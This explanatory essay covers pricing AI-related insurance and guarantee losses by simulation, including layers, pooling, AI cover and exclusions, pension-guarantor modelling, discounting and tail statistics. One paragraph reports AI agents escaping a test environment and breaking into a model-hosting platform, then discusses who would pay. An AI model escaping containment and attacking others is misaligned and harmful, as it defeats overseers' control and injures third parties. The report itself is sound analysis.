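# Pricing correlated catastrophic losses from AI by simulation

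## What insurers and guarantors promise, and which AI losses are at issue

An insurance policy, a bank's guarantee of a customer's debt and a government's pledge to cover losses above some threshold are all contingent liabilities, meaning obligations to pay only if some uncertain event happens. Whoever takes one on must decide in advance what to charge for it and how much money to hold in case of a bad outcome. For car accidents and kitchen fires, insurers can mostly work this out from decades of claims. Hurricanes and terrorist attacks are rarer and affect many people at once, and there are too few past claims to rely on. Insurers therefore use computers to simulate many thousands of possible futures, calculate what they would pay in each, and study the spread of the results. The same method might suit losses from artificial intelligence, because their record is even shorter and many firms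 build on the same few AI models, so one fault could bring claims from all of them at once.

### The promise and its parts

In an insurance contract, the insured, a firm or a household, pays a fixed sum called the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for specified losses over a set period, usually a year. In a guarantee, a third party called the guarantor, often a government, promises to pay a debt if the debtor cannot. The guarantor usually pays nothing, but may owe a great deal in the rare cases when the debtor fails. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy, so that part of a hurricane's cost moves from a regional insurer to a reinsurer with policies around the world.

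Insurers rarely promise to pay a whole loss. The insured bears the first part, the deductible, and the limit is the most that the insurer will pay. A layer is the part of a loss that a contract pays, from its attachment point upwards until the payments reach the limit. For a loss X, an attachment point A and a limit L, the insurer pays min(max(X − A, 0), L). Suppose a manufacturer bears the first $1 million of any loss, one insurer sells it a $9 million layer above that, and a second insurer sells it a $15 million layer above $10 million. An $18 million fire then costs the manufacturer $1 million, the first insurer $9 million and the second $8 million. A $40 million fire exhausts both layers, and the manufacturer pays the remaining $16 million. Few claims reach the upper layers, so insurers have the least claims history for the layers that cover catastrophes.

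Insurers back these promises with premiums, reserves and capital. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 bakeries against fire for a year. Each bakery has a 1% chance of a fire, and a fire costs $200,000. The expected loss, which is the average payout over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, is $2,000 per bakery, or $2 million in all. The insurer charges each bakery a premium of $2,600, collecting $2.6 million in advance to pay for future fires. By December, eleven bakeries have had fires. The insurer has settled eight claims and still owes about $600,000 on the other three, so it records a reserve of $600,000 for fires that have already happened. If 25 bakeries had burned, claims would have reached $5 million, and the insurer would have paid the $2.4 million not covered by premiums out of its capital, the money it holds to survive losses larger than it expected.

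### Why pooling works

A margin of $600 per policy is enough for the bakery insurer because the fires are independent. With 1,000 bakeries, it should expect about ten fires a year, give or take three. Ignoring running costs, it has to draw on its capital if there are fourteen or more, which happens in roughly one year in seven. With 100,000 bakeries, it would need a margin of only about $70 per policy for the same chance of a shortfall.

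If n losses are independent, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how far outcomes typically fall from the mean), their total has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n. The standard deviation as a fraction of the expected total is therefore σ/(μ√n), which shrinks as n grows. By the law of large numbers, the average loss over many bakeries is predictable even though nobody can predict whether a given bakery will burn, so a small margin over expected loss is enough to cover the remaining uncertainty. This argument requires the losses to be independent, and they are not when a single fire can spread through a town.

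### Three kinds of AI loss

AI losses vary widely in how well they fit this description. Two useful questions are how many firms a single event harms and whether the responsible party can pay.

Insurance best fits separate errors at single firms. The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for underwriters at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members in mid-2025 because the market had no underwriting or claims data on AI. One of its scenarios was an AI system that gives a professional firm's clients wrong advice. A law firm that files a brief with invented citations is a familiar example of such an error. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored AI losses against six conditions condensed from Berliner's 1982 checklist: the loss happens by chance, the insurer can estimate its probability and size, losses are independent, the worst loss has a bound,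 there is a premium that both sides can accept, and the insured does not cause the loss on purpose. Hallucination, meaning confident false output, met all six. I expect some correlation even here, since two law firms using the same model are exposed to the same kinds of error, but each firm's lawyers still have to miss the error on their own.

A shared failure is one event that causes losses at many insured firms together. Suppose the provider of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many other products run on, ships an update that makes the model hallucinate on one class of prompts. Every firm that built on the model then starts making the same mistake in the same week. Leung and colleagues found that this case fails three of the six conditions: independence, a bound on the worst loss, and a workable premium. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide for corporate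 buyers, lists dependence on AI vendors among the mechanisms that raise severity, correlation and uncertainty. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the RAND think tank, identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause losses to accumulate across lines of insurance.

Other losses at issue are catastrophes that exceed the assets of the firm responsible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons or conduct cyberattacks. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's view that no single insurer, and potentially not the whole industry, could underwrite cover to match a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers prefer to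 over-warn in listing documents, so this is weak evidence about how likely such an incident is, but it fairly describes the difficulty of insuring losses that large. CBS News put the company's expected value above $1 trillion, but much of that value would vanish in the same disaster that produced the claims. Unpaid losses fall on the victims, or on a government that has promised to step in or feels obliged to.

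The kinds overlap at the edges, since a bad enough shared failure could also bankrupt the model's provider. Sorting them still helps clarify a disagreement in the literature. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Geneva Association analysis that found generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) fails three of Berliner's criteria and strains five more. That analysis covers generative AI as a whole, whereas Leung and colleagues went threat by threat and found that much of it passes. Their finding seems more useful for pricing, because insurers cover particular losses.

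### Who sells AI cover

Businesses say they want insurance against AI risks, so lack of demand does not appear to be the obstacle. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, an international body of insurance chief executives, presents a survey of 600 people who influence corporate insurance purchases in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. They were not committing to buy, so actual demand may be lower. Firms with high exposure and severe past failures were the most interested, which gives insurers reason to be wary.

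The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold AI cover since 2018. Its aiSure product backs an AI vendor's guarantee to customers that its AI will perform at a certain level. The limit goes up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The newer sellers are mostly managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while insurers carry the risk. Leung and colleagues list Armilla, which launched its liability policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026; the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers $50 million and ties its cover to an audit; and Testudo, which began underwriting in January 2026.

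These limits would cover a bad year at a mid-sized firm but are close to negligible for the largest AI developers. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Journal that those companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and benefits from talk of scarcity, but the public limits support his claim.

Some policies also cover less than their names suggest. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that insure only a model the buyer has declared, and only for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the insured cannot explain. Under a strict reading, that exclusion would rule out most large language models.

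According to the Journal article, insurers often underwrite AI policies by testing how likely the client's system is to make errors. They call this simulation too, but it differs from simulating possible futures. Insurers can use it to measure one system's error rate, but they learn very little from it about how many clients would claim in the same month.

### Exclusions and silence

Other insurers are writing AI out of their policies. Verisk, an American company whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard policy forms, issued three optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the ordinary policy that covers a business when it injures someone or damages property. They took effect on 1 January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reproduced Verisk's descriptions:

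- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (defamation, for example) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury part.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for a firm's products and completed work.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. That number overstates how far insurers have withdrawn cover, because a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show that any policy contains it. AIG told the Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, has gone further and filed an "absolute" AI exclusion that applies to cover for directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. Marsh, the largest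 insurance broker, told leading insurers in a letter that such exclusions were a backward step and that it would steer clients elsewhere. Marsh acts for buyers, so the letter is partly a negotiating position.

AI exposure is "silent" when an older policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. Carrier Management (2026) relayed a report's warning that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks. If so, they collect no premium for AI losses that they may still have to pay. Aon, another large broker, estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to the Journal. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* attributes a figure of the same size to AIUC. Both firms have a commercial interest in the issue, and the two figures may be the same estimate.

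Leung and colleagues used public materials as of May 2026 to build a matrix of 55 AI threats against 26 insurance items (14 AI products, six older lines and six exclusion regimes). Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 cells.

| Code | Meaning | Cells | Share of the 461 cells with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public materials name the threat or describe cover broad enough to include it | 243 | 52.7% |
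| Silent | Neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | Expressly removes it | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position | Irrelevant, or too little public evidence | 969 | – |

The authors coded insurers' public claims and did not examine policy wording, so a product page that mentions hallucination was enough for an "affirmative" code. They treat the 52.7% as an upper bound. The cells also carry equal weight regardless of how much money is involved, and more than half of the columns are AI products. This is how silent cells can make up only about a quarter of the 461 cells with a position, while brokers estimate that silent exposure makes up nine tenths of the insured risk. No public product in the set covers the accumulation of losses across insurers from a failed foundation model, and this result depends little on the coding and weighting choices.

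### Claims so far

Insurers have paid little for AI losses to date. In November 2026 Allianz Commercial, the corporate insurance arm of the German group Allianz, published *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*. According to IT-Online's summary, the insurer is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. These include accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles, and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI. Allianz thinks such cases could easily cost the industry around $100 million in total, but that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers.

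Allianz Commercial sorts claims by the part AI played. AI may be the direct cause, as when it gives wrong advice, or a material factor in a wider dispute, such as a suit over exaggerated AI capabilities. It may also help a criminal, as deepfakes do. Finally, a firm may depend on AI so heavily that an unrelated outage lasts longer and costs more. These categories don't reflect how many firms one event hits, so they don't correspond to the three kinds above.

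Allianz calls confirmed losses the tip of the iceberg. Its better argument, published in July in *AI Risk*, is that claims handlers often cannot prove AI's part in a fraud or a cyberattack, so they record the loss under another category. Allianz also cites rising counts of AI-related American securities class actions (22 by August 2026, against 16 in all of 2025) and of incidents in a database of the MIT AI Risk Initiative (453 in 2025, against 179 in 2023). More reporting may explain part of the second increase, and Allianz, as an insurer, has a commercial interest in saying that losses are undercounted. Still, insurance figures do leave out part of the largest known losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has given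 indemnities (promises to reimburse others for claims against them) with no cap.

In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (December 2026), by the London law firm Stewarts, argues that a victim's cyber policy would probably cover such an attack, because typical policies cover unauthorised access regardless of who or what gained it, and few cyber insurers have adopted AI exclusions. The operator of the agents is less well protected, because its own cyber policy does not automatically cover attacks on others, and its professional cover generally requires someone to show that the operator did something wrong.

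None of this gives actuaries enough data to set prices. Leung and colleagues found no AI product with a published loss triangle, the table that tracks how claims from each year grow as they settle, and when they wrote, Armilla and AIUC had been selling their policies for less than two years. In a companion study, they matched the threats they had identified to 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift, the slow decay of a model's accuracy as the world changes, had seven affirmative cells in the matrix but no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative cells.

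## Valuing a promise by averaging over simulated paths

An actuary with too few past claims can still describe how a loss might come about: how often an event happens, how much harm it does, who is liable and what the contract pays. A computer then simulates this process many thousands of times. Each run, from the start of the promise to its end, is one simulated path, and the average payout over all the paths is an estimate of the expected loss. This is called the Monte Carlo method.

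### One path, step by step

Take a guarantor that promises to pay up to $5 billion over the next ten years if an AI developer cannot meet its liabilities after a disaster. To value the promise, the computer repeats these steps:

1. Draw whether and when an event occurs. If the chance is 0.4% a year, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each year, and the event happens in the first year whose number is below 0.004.
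2. Draw the size of the harm from a probability curve on which moderate losses are common and huge ones rare.
3. Apply the law. Courts may hold the developer liable for only part of the harm, or a statute may limit damages.
4. Apply the contract. The guarantor subtracts whatever others must pay first and stops at its cap.
5. Discount the payout, which means converting a future sum into its value today.
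6. Record the result, which is zero if no event occurred.

On one path, an event in year five might do $12 billion of harm. Courts hold the developer liable for $9 billion, but it can pay only $3 billion. That leaves $6 billion unpaid, so the guarantor pays its maximum of $5 billion. At 4% interest, $5 billion five years from now is worth about $4.1 billion today, and the simulation records that amount for the path. It records zero for about 96% of the paths.

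Karimi and Shokrollahi (2026), in *Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance and CAT Bonds under Climate Uncertainty*, follow much the same order for weather disasters. They draw a path for the temperature, then the number of disasters, which are more likely at higher temperatures, and then the size of each one. They add up the losses, apply the layer formula to the total, discount the result and average over the paths. Because the rate of disasters varies along each path, the risk can change during the contract. This would matter for AI, since more firms adopt it every year. Random variation in temperature also raises the expected number of disasters, even if the average temperature stays the same. The rate in their model grows exponentially with temperature, so a hot path adds more disasters than an equally cool path removes.

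### Adding the firm's own assets

The layer formula also works for a guarantee, with the firm's assets A as the attachment point and the guarantor's cap C as the limit. On a liability of X, the guarantor pays min(max(X − A, 0), C). Because assets change over time, unlike a contractual attachment point, the simulation also has to generate A on every path.

This formula has the shape of a put option, a contract that gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price. The right to sell a share for $100 is worth $30 if the share falls to $70, and nothing if it rises to $120. In 1977 the economist Robert Merton used this similarity to value deposit insurance and loan guarantees. If a firm owes $10 billion and has assets of $7 billion when the debt falls due, its lenders are $3 billion short. A guarantor that covers the shortfall has in effect sold them the right to sell the firm's assets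 for $10 billion.

The standard option formula then gives a price. Suppose the firm has $12 billion of assets, owes $10 billion due in a year, and the interest rate is 4%. If the value of its assets typically moves by 20% a year, the guarantee is worth about $144 million. If it typically moves by 40%, the guarantee is worth about $770 million, although the firm's balance sheet looks the same today. If the guarantor charges the same fee in both cases, the owners have a reason to take more risk, because they keep the gains and the guarantor bears much of the loss.

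Merton's loan is a debt fixed in advance, whereas an AI catastrophe creates the debt and also destroys much of the firm's value. Simulation can handle both effects, but only if the modeller draws the liability and the assets together. If a developer with $3 billion of assets faces a $5 billion liability, the guarantor pays $2 billion. If the disaster has also cut those assets to $1 billion, the guarantor pays $4 billion. A model that draws assets independently of disasters would miss the extra $2 billion.

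### How many paths are enough

A simpler promise can be valued by hand. A guarantor covers a single $5 billion loss for one year, the chance of the loss is 0.4%, and the insured firm has no assets to contribute. The expected loss is 0.004 × $5 billion, or $20 million. Because we know this value exactly, we can use the example to show how far a simulated average can stray from it.

With 10,000 paths, the computer should draw the loss about 40 times. By chance, it may draw the loss 34 times in one run and 46 times in another, which would give estimates of the expected loss of $17 million and $23 million. The standard error measures the typical size of this error, and equals the standard deviation of the payout divided by the square root of the number of paths. The standard deviation here is $5 billion × √(0.004 × 0.996), or about $316 million, so the standard error is about $316 million / √10,000,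 or $3.2 million.

| Paths | Expected number with a loss | Standard error | Error as a share of the $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | $31.6 million | 158% |
| 10,000 | 40 | $3.2 million | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | $0.32 million | 1.6% |

With only 100 paths, two simulations in three would contain no loss and would value the promise at zero. Kirke (2026), in *Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Catastrophe Insurance Tail-Risk Pricing*, points out that one more decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many paths, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. A detailed catastrophe model can take minutes or hours per path, and a million paths at one minute each would occupy a single computer for almost two years. The problem is worst for high layers, because few paths reach them. If a layer attaches at a loss that only 3% of paths exceed, about 300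 of 10,000 paths produce a payout.

Importance sampling reduces the error without adding paths. The modeller makes the rare event more common in the simulation and shrinks each recorded payout to compensate. Suppose the computer draws the $5 billion loss on half of all paths. That is 125 times too often, so each loss counts for 1/125 of its size, or $40 million. Half of the paths record $40 million and the rest record zero, so the average is still $20 million. With 10,000 paths, the standard error falls to $0.2 million. Ordinary simulation would need about 2.5 million paths to match that.

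Importance sampling requires the modeller to know where the bad outcomes lie and how likely they are in the original model. Kirke compared it with a method run on a simulated quantum computer, which in theory needs far fewer runs. Importance sampling easily beat the quantum method when the losses followed a known formula. Kirke adds that importance sampling has no such advantage when the losses come from a long chain of physical and financial models with no formula for the result. Modellers can still raise the probability of an input they chose themselves, such as the annual chance of an event. But a route to disaster that they did not think to make more common will hardly ever appear in the simulation, and they will not be able to tell from the small standard error that it is missing.

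Simulating more paths reduces only the error from random draws. If the true chance of this guarantor's $5 billion loss is 0.8%, the expected loss is $40 million, but a simulation that assumes 0.4% will still average $20 million over a billion paths. The average also doesn't match the payout in any single year. At 0.4%, the guarantor pays nothing in 249 years out of 250 and $5 billion in the other, so insurers also report value at risk and tail value at risk.

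### When the average never settles

Some loss curves have no finite average to estimate. Under a power law, also called a Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A lower index makes huge losses more common. The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less.

If α = 1 and the smallest loss is $1 billion, one event in ten exceeds $10 billion, one in a hundred exceeds $100 billion, and one in a thousand exceeds $1 trillion. Because losses become larger exactly as fast as they become rarer, every tenfold band of losses, starting with $1 billion to $10 billion, adds the same $2.3 billion to the average. In a simulation, the running average keeps drifting and then jumping when a record loss arrives, however many paths the computer draws.

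The square-root rule fails when the index is between 1 and 2, because the variance is infinite even though the mean is finite. At 1.5, the error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of paths, so one more digit of accuracy takes about a thousand times as many paths. Kirke uses an index of 1.5 to approximate the severity of American hurricane property damage, so even a well-studied peril may lie in this range.

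The choice of curve can hide the problem. Kirke drew 20,000 losses from that power law and then fitted a lognormal curve to them, which is common in actuarial practice but has a much thinner tail. About two losses in a billion exceed 100 times the minimum under the fitted curve, compared with one in a thousand under the original power law. This doesn't bias Kirke's comparison, since every method used the same fitted curve, but it would greatly affect a price.

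A cap on the payout restores the average. No path can record more than the cap, so the mean and the variance are both finite and the square-root rule works again. For a smallest loss of $1 billion, the average payout per event is:

| Cap on the payout | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1 | Tail index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $50 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.9 billion | $13.1 billion |
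| $500 billion | $2.9 billion | $7.2 billion | $43.7 billion |
| None | $3.0 billion | infinite | infinite |

With a $5 billion cap, the three answers differ by less than a factor of two, so a guarantor can set a rough price without knowing the tail index well, but with a $500 billion cap they differ by a factor of 15. Real losses cannot exceed the world's wealth, so the average is finite even for an unlimited promise. But when the tail index is 1 or less, the price of such a promise depends largely on the modeller's guess at that ceiling.

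### The American pension guarantor

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a US federal agency, values its promises this way. It insures private pension plans that promise a set retirement income. One program covers about 23,000 plans, most of them sponsored by a single employer. The other covers about 1,335 multiemployer plans, which unions run jointly with several employers in an industry. By law the two programs cannot share money. PBGC also caps its guarantee. According to Hindustan Times' *Pensions Trusted by Millions of Industrial Workers Make a Surprising Comeback*, a member of a failed multiemployer plan with 30 years of work would receive at most $12,870 a year.

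Each path in PBGC's model starts with a sequence of interest rates, stock returns, inflation and wages. From these the model projects each plan's assets and the benefits it owes. For single-employer plans, it also simulates which sponsoring companies go bankrupt. If a bankrupt company leaves an underfunded plan, the claim on PBGC is the present value of the benefits PBGC will have to pay, minus the plan's assets and anything PBGC recovers from the company. This claim has the same form as the put option's payoff. A claim on the multiemployer program arises when a plan itself runs out of money.

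PBGC's *FY 2024 Projections Report*, published in January 2026, uses 500 simulated economies. The agency ran its multiemployer model once in each economy. It ran its single-employer model ten times in each, with different random bankruptcies, for a total of 5,000 paths. The ten repeats reduce the random variation from which companies fail, but they add little information about market crashes because the 5,000 paths still contain only 500 economies.

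Neither program runs out of money by September 2034 on any simulated path. The multiemployer program remains solvent beyond 2064 on 67% of paths. On the worst of the 500 paths, it runs out of money in 2039.

The multiemployer results also show how a few bad paths can dominate an average. The program's median net position (assets minus liabilities) in 2034 is a surplus of $7.4 billion, but its mean is a deficit of $1.6 billion. New claims over the decade have a median of $0.7 billion, a mean of $9.6 billion and a 99th percentile of $112.2 billion. About five of the 500 paths lie at or beyond that percentile, and they account for more than a tenth of the mean claims. Another set of 500 might easily contain three or eight such paths, which would move the mean by around half a billion dollars. PBGC attributes the bad paths mainly to market losses that hit many plans together, so pooling 1,335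 plans gives much less protection than it would if they failed independently.

A simulation's assumptions can affect its results more than the random draws do. When PBGC lowered the assumed yearly change in hours worked under these plans by one percentage point, the program's average fund balance reached zero in 2058, but in the main projection it is still about $15 billion in 2064. A 2012 law requires the agency to commission an independent review of its models every year, as PBGC's *Athena PIMS Peer Review* describes.

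In August 2019, BenefitsPRO's *Clock ticking on PBGC multiemployer insurance program* reported that PBGC's program had a 99% chance of insolvency by the end of fiscal year 2025. It ended that year with a surplus of $2.6 billion, according to PBGC's *FY 2025 Annual Report*. PBGC's projections assume that the law will not change, but in 2021 Congress funded a rescue of failing plans, which PBGC now expects to cost $79.1 billion. The missed forecast is therefore only weak evidence about the model's quality. Rising stock markets helped too. One ironworkers' fund in New England went from about 70% of the money it needed to fully funded within ten years, as Hindustan Times reports. A guarantee becomes cheaper when the insured party's assets grow, just as a put option does when the share price rises. Simulated odds for an AI guarantee would need the same caution, since a government could rewrite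 liability law after the first disaster.

### The dispute over discounting

The choice of discounting method can turn a projected profit into a loss. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* values the $1.9 trillion of loans and guarantees that the federal government expects to issue that year. It projects that the loans and guarantees will save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime under one method and cost it $51.9 billion under another, based on the same projected cash flows.

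The first method follows the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, which requires agencies to discount at the interest rate on US Treasury securities. PBGC also discounts at a Treasury rate, using the simulated 30-year rate on each path. The second method, fair value, adds a charge for market risk, the part of a risk that moves with the whole economy. Borrowers default most in recessions, and private investors demand extra return for bearing losses at such times. The two methods give nearly the same cost where there is little market risk. For housing and real estate programs, fair value adds 2.3 percentage points to the average cost per dollar lent. For guarantees on loans from small business investment companies, which are far more exposed to the economy, it adds 20.8 points.

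CBO considers fair value the more comprehensive measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* gives the supporters' argument that the cost of a program should reflect the market risks it carries. Defenders of Treasury rates argue that the government borrows at those rates and can wait out a recession that would ruin a private lender. They also argue that a budget should record money the government expects to spend, and the government never pays anyone the charge for market risk. This is a good argument about budgets but a weaker one about prices. Taxpayers bear the losses in a recession, when they can least afford them, so a guarantor that charges only expected loss provides protection against bad times for free. In figures compiled in *Hidden Liabilities Misleading Credit Accounting Fuels Federal Deficits* by the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group that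 favours fair value, the gap between the two methods was between about $60 billion and $92 billion in every year from 2023 to 2026, in 2023 dollars.

Raising the discount rate to add this charge would wrongly make a riskier promise to pay look cheaper. A $5 billion payout ten years from now is worth $3.4 billion today at 4% but only $2.3 billion at 8%. A higher rate makes sense for a loan, because the lender owns it and it loses value when it becomes riskier. For student, commercial and consumer loans, CBO instead multiplies the projected losses by a factor that reflects what investors charge for market risk, then discounts at Treasury rates. With a factor of two, the $20 million expected loss on the $5 billion guarantee becomes $40 million.

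For an AI guarantee, the right factor depends on the kind of disaster. An accident at one developer with no wider effects carries little market risk, so the two methods would give similar answers. A shared failure that shut down thousands of firms could itself cause a recession, and a guarantor would have to raise the money during it.

Market prices are of little help in choosing the number. CBO warns that its own risk premiums may be too low where few comparable assets trade. Karimi and Shokrollahi point out that no combination of traded assets reproduces a catastrophe loss, so trading doesn't determine a unique price. They rerun the simulation under several sets of deliberately pessimistic probabilities and report the lowest and highest values. Importance sampling also alters the probabilities, but it cancels the change with weights. Here the modeller leaves the altered probabilities in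 place, because the extra expected loss is the charge for risk. Raising the annual chance of the $5 billion loss from 0.4% to between 0.5% and 0.8% would make the guarantee worth between $25 million and $40 million a year before discounting.

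## What tail statistics measure and what they leave out

The $5 billion guarantee with a 0.4% annual chance of loss has an expected annual loss of $20 million, but in any year the guarantor would pay either nothing or $5 billion. Insurers therefore also report tail statistics, which describe the rare, expensive outcomes. They use these to decide how much capital to hold, and the cost of that capital can make up most of a price.

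### The exceedance curve and the return period

The simplest tail figure is the probability of loss, P(X > 0), which is 0.4% for the guarantee. It would also be 0.4% if the guarantee were for $50 billion, so insurers need a figure that takes size into account. The exceedance probability is the chance that a year's loss is larger than some amount x:

EP(x) = P(X > x) = 1 − P(X ≤ x)

The exceedance curve plots, for each amount x, the probability that the loss exceeds x. The guarantee's curve is at 0.4% for all amounts below $5 billion and at zero from $5 billion up.

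For an insurer that faces several possible events, the curve has several steps. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, ranks the events from the most expensive down. If the events are independent and event j has annual probability pⱼ, the chance of a loss at least as large as event i's is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pᵢ). Suppose an insurer faces a $12 billion event with a 0.2% chance, a $5 billion event with a 0.4% chance and a $1 billion event with a 2% chance:

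| Loss of at least | Calculation | Annual chance | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | 1 − 0.998 | 0.2% | 500 years |
| $5 billion | 1 − 0.998 × 0.996 | 0.6% | 167 years |
| $1 billion | 1 − 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.98 | 2.6% | 39 years |

This curve covers the largest single event in a year. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) distinguishes it from the aggregate curve, which covers the year's total. The two barely differ when events are rare, but they could differ a lot for AI. Ten $500 million outages of a popular model in one year would count as $5 billion on the aggregate curve but only $500 million on the single-event curve.

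The return period is the reciprocal of the annual exceedance probability, so a "1-in-200-year loss" is an amount that losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding in the coming year. People often misread it to mean that such losses arrive 200 years apart, or that an insurer is safe for a long time after one. If years are independent, the average wait is 200 years, but the chance of exceeding the amount at least once is 5% in ten years and 14% in thirty, and there is a 37% chance of never exceeding it in 200 years. Estimating a return period doesn't require 200 years of records, so the term can apply to AI, but then the 0.5% comes entirely from the model.

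One of the frequent questions in the Lloyd's Market Association guide is why 1-in-100-year losses happen every few years. This is partly because each return period applies to only one portfolio or hazard. If thirty independent regions each have a 1% chance each year of exceeding their own 1-in-100-year loss, at least one will exceed it in about one year in four.

Insurers often pick a return period, read the loss off the curve, and call it the probable maximum loss (PML). The name is misleading because the loss is unlikely and larger ones are possible. A PML also has to be stated with its return period, since the guarantee's 200-year PML is zero and its 500-year PML is $5 billion. American regulators use PMLs at set return periods in their capital formula, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018).

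In Carrier Management (2015), the founder of AIR, a leading catastrophe modelling company, argued that PMLs give only a partial picture of an insurer's large losses, despite having spent much of a career promoting exceedance curves. The founder proposed adding losses from events whose return period refers to the hazard, such as a 1-in-100-year hurricane. An insurer with most of its houses in one city may have a modest 100-year PML because strong hurricanes seldom hit that city, and still go bankrupt when one does. The equivalent for AI would be to choose an event, such as a three-day outage at the largest model provider, and work out what each insurer would pay.

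### Value at risk and tail value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) at level p is the smallest amount x for which P(X ≤ x) is at least p. The guarantor pays nothing with probability 99.6%, so its VaR at 99.5%, the level European solvency rules use, is zero. It would still be zero if the guarantee were for $5 trillion. VaR is zero at every level up to 99.6% and $5 billion at every higher level.

Tail value at risk (TVaR) is the average loss over the worst outcomes. At the 99.5% level, the worst 0.5% of outcomes consist of the 0.4% in which the guarantor pays $5 billion and another 0.1% in which it pays nothing. The average is (0.4 × $5 billion + 0.1 × $0) / 0.5, or $4 billion. In general:

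TVaR_p = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from p to 1

*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) contrasts VaR with TVaR, which is also called expected shortfall. VaR is the smallest loss among the worst cases, so it doesn't depend on how large the other losses are. TVaR is the average loss across all the worst cases.

Small differences in how TVaR is defined can change its value greatly when losses are all-or-nothing. The Lloyd's Market Association guide defines TVaR as the mean of all losses greater than a fixed point. If that point is the guarantee's VaR of zero, the result is $5 billion. Another common version averages all losses at least as large as VaR. Here that includes every year without a claim, so the result is $20 million. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that the definitions agree when losses vary continuously but can differ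 when a single loss amount has a large probability. Only the version that averages a fixed share of outcomes, which gives $4 billion, keeps its mathematical properties in every case.

VaR can also be impossible to estimate by simulation. The documentation of Aggregate, a software package for modelling insurance losses, lists 99.6%, or 250 years, as the level that the rating agencies AM Best and S&P use. The guarantee has a 0.4% chance of losing $5 billion, which is exactly at this threshold. With 10,000 paths, the modeller reads the VaR from the 40th worst path. About half of all simulations will contain at least 40 losses and give a VaR of $5 billion, while the rest will give zero. Adding more paths does not fix this, because the probability of loss is still exactly at the threshold. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the average over the worst 0.4% of paths does converge as paths are added, in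 this case to $5 billion.

VaR is usually defended as robust, meaning that small changes to the assumed probabilities of extreme losses hardly affect it. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in their survey *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, reply that measures such as TVaR are meant to respond to the tail. Suppose several models of AI losses agree that the 99.5% VaR is $10 billion and that losses beyond it follow a power law, but disagree about the tail index α. TVaR is then $10 billion × α/(α − 1), which is $20 billion if α is 2, $30 billion if it is 1.5, and $110 billion if it is 1.1. The disagreement changes TVaR but not VaR, and calculating TVaR does not show which index is right.

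TVaR also depends on assumptions about how often disasters happen. Karimi and Shokrollahi found that a model with a constant disaster rate gave a 99.5% TVaR about 13.7% lower than one in which warming raised the rate.

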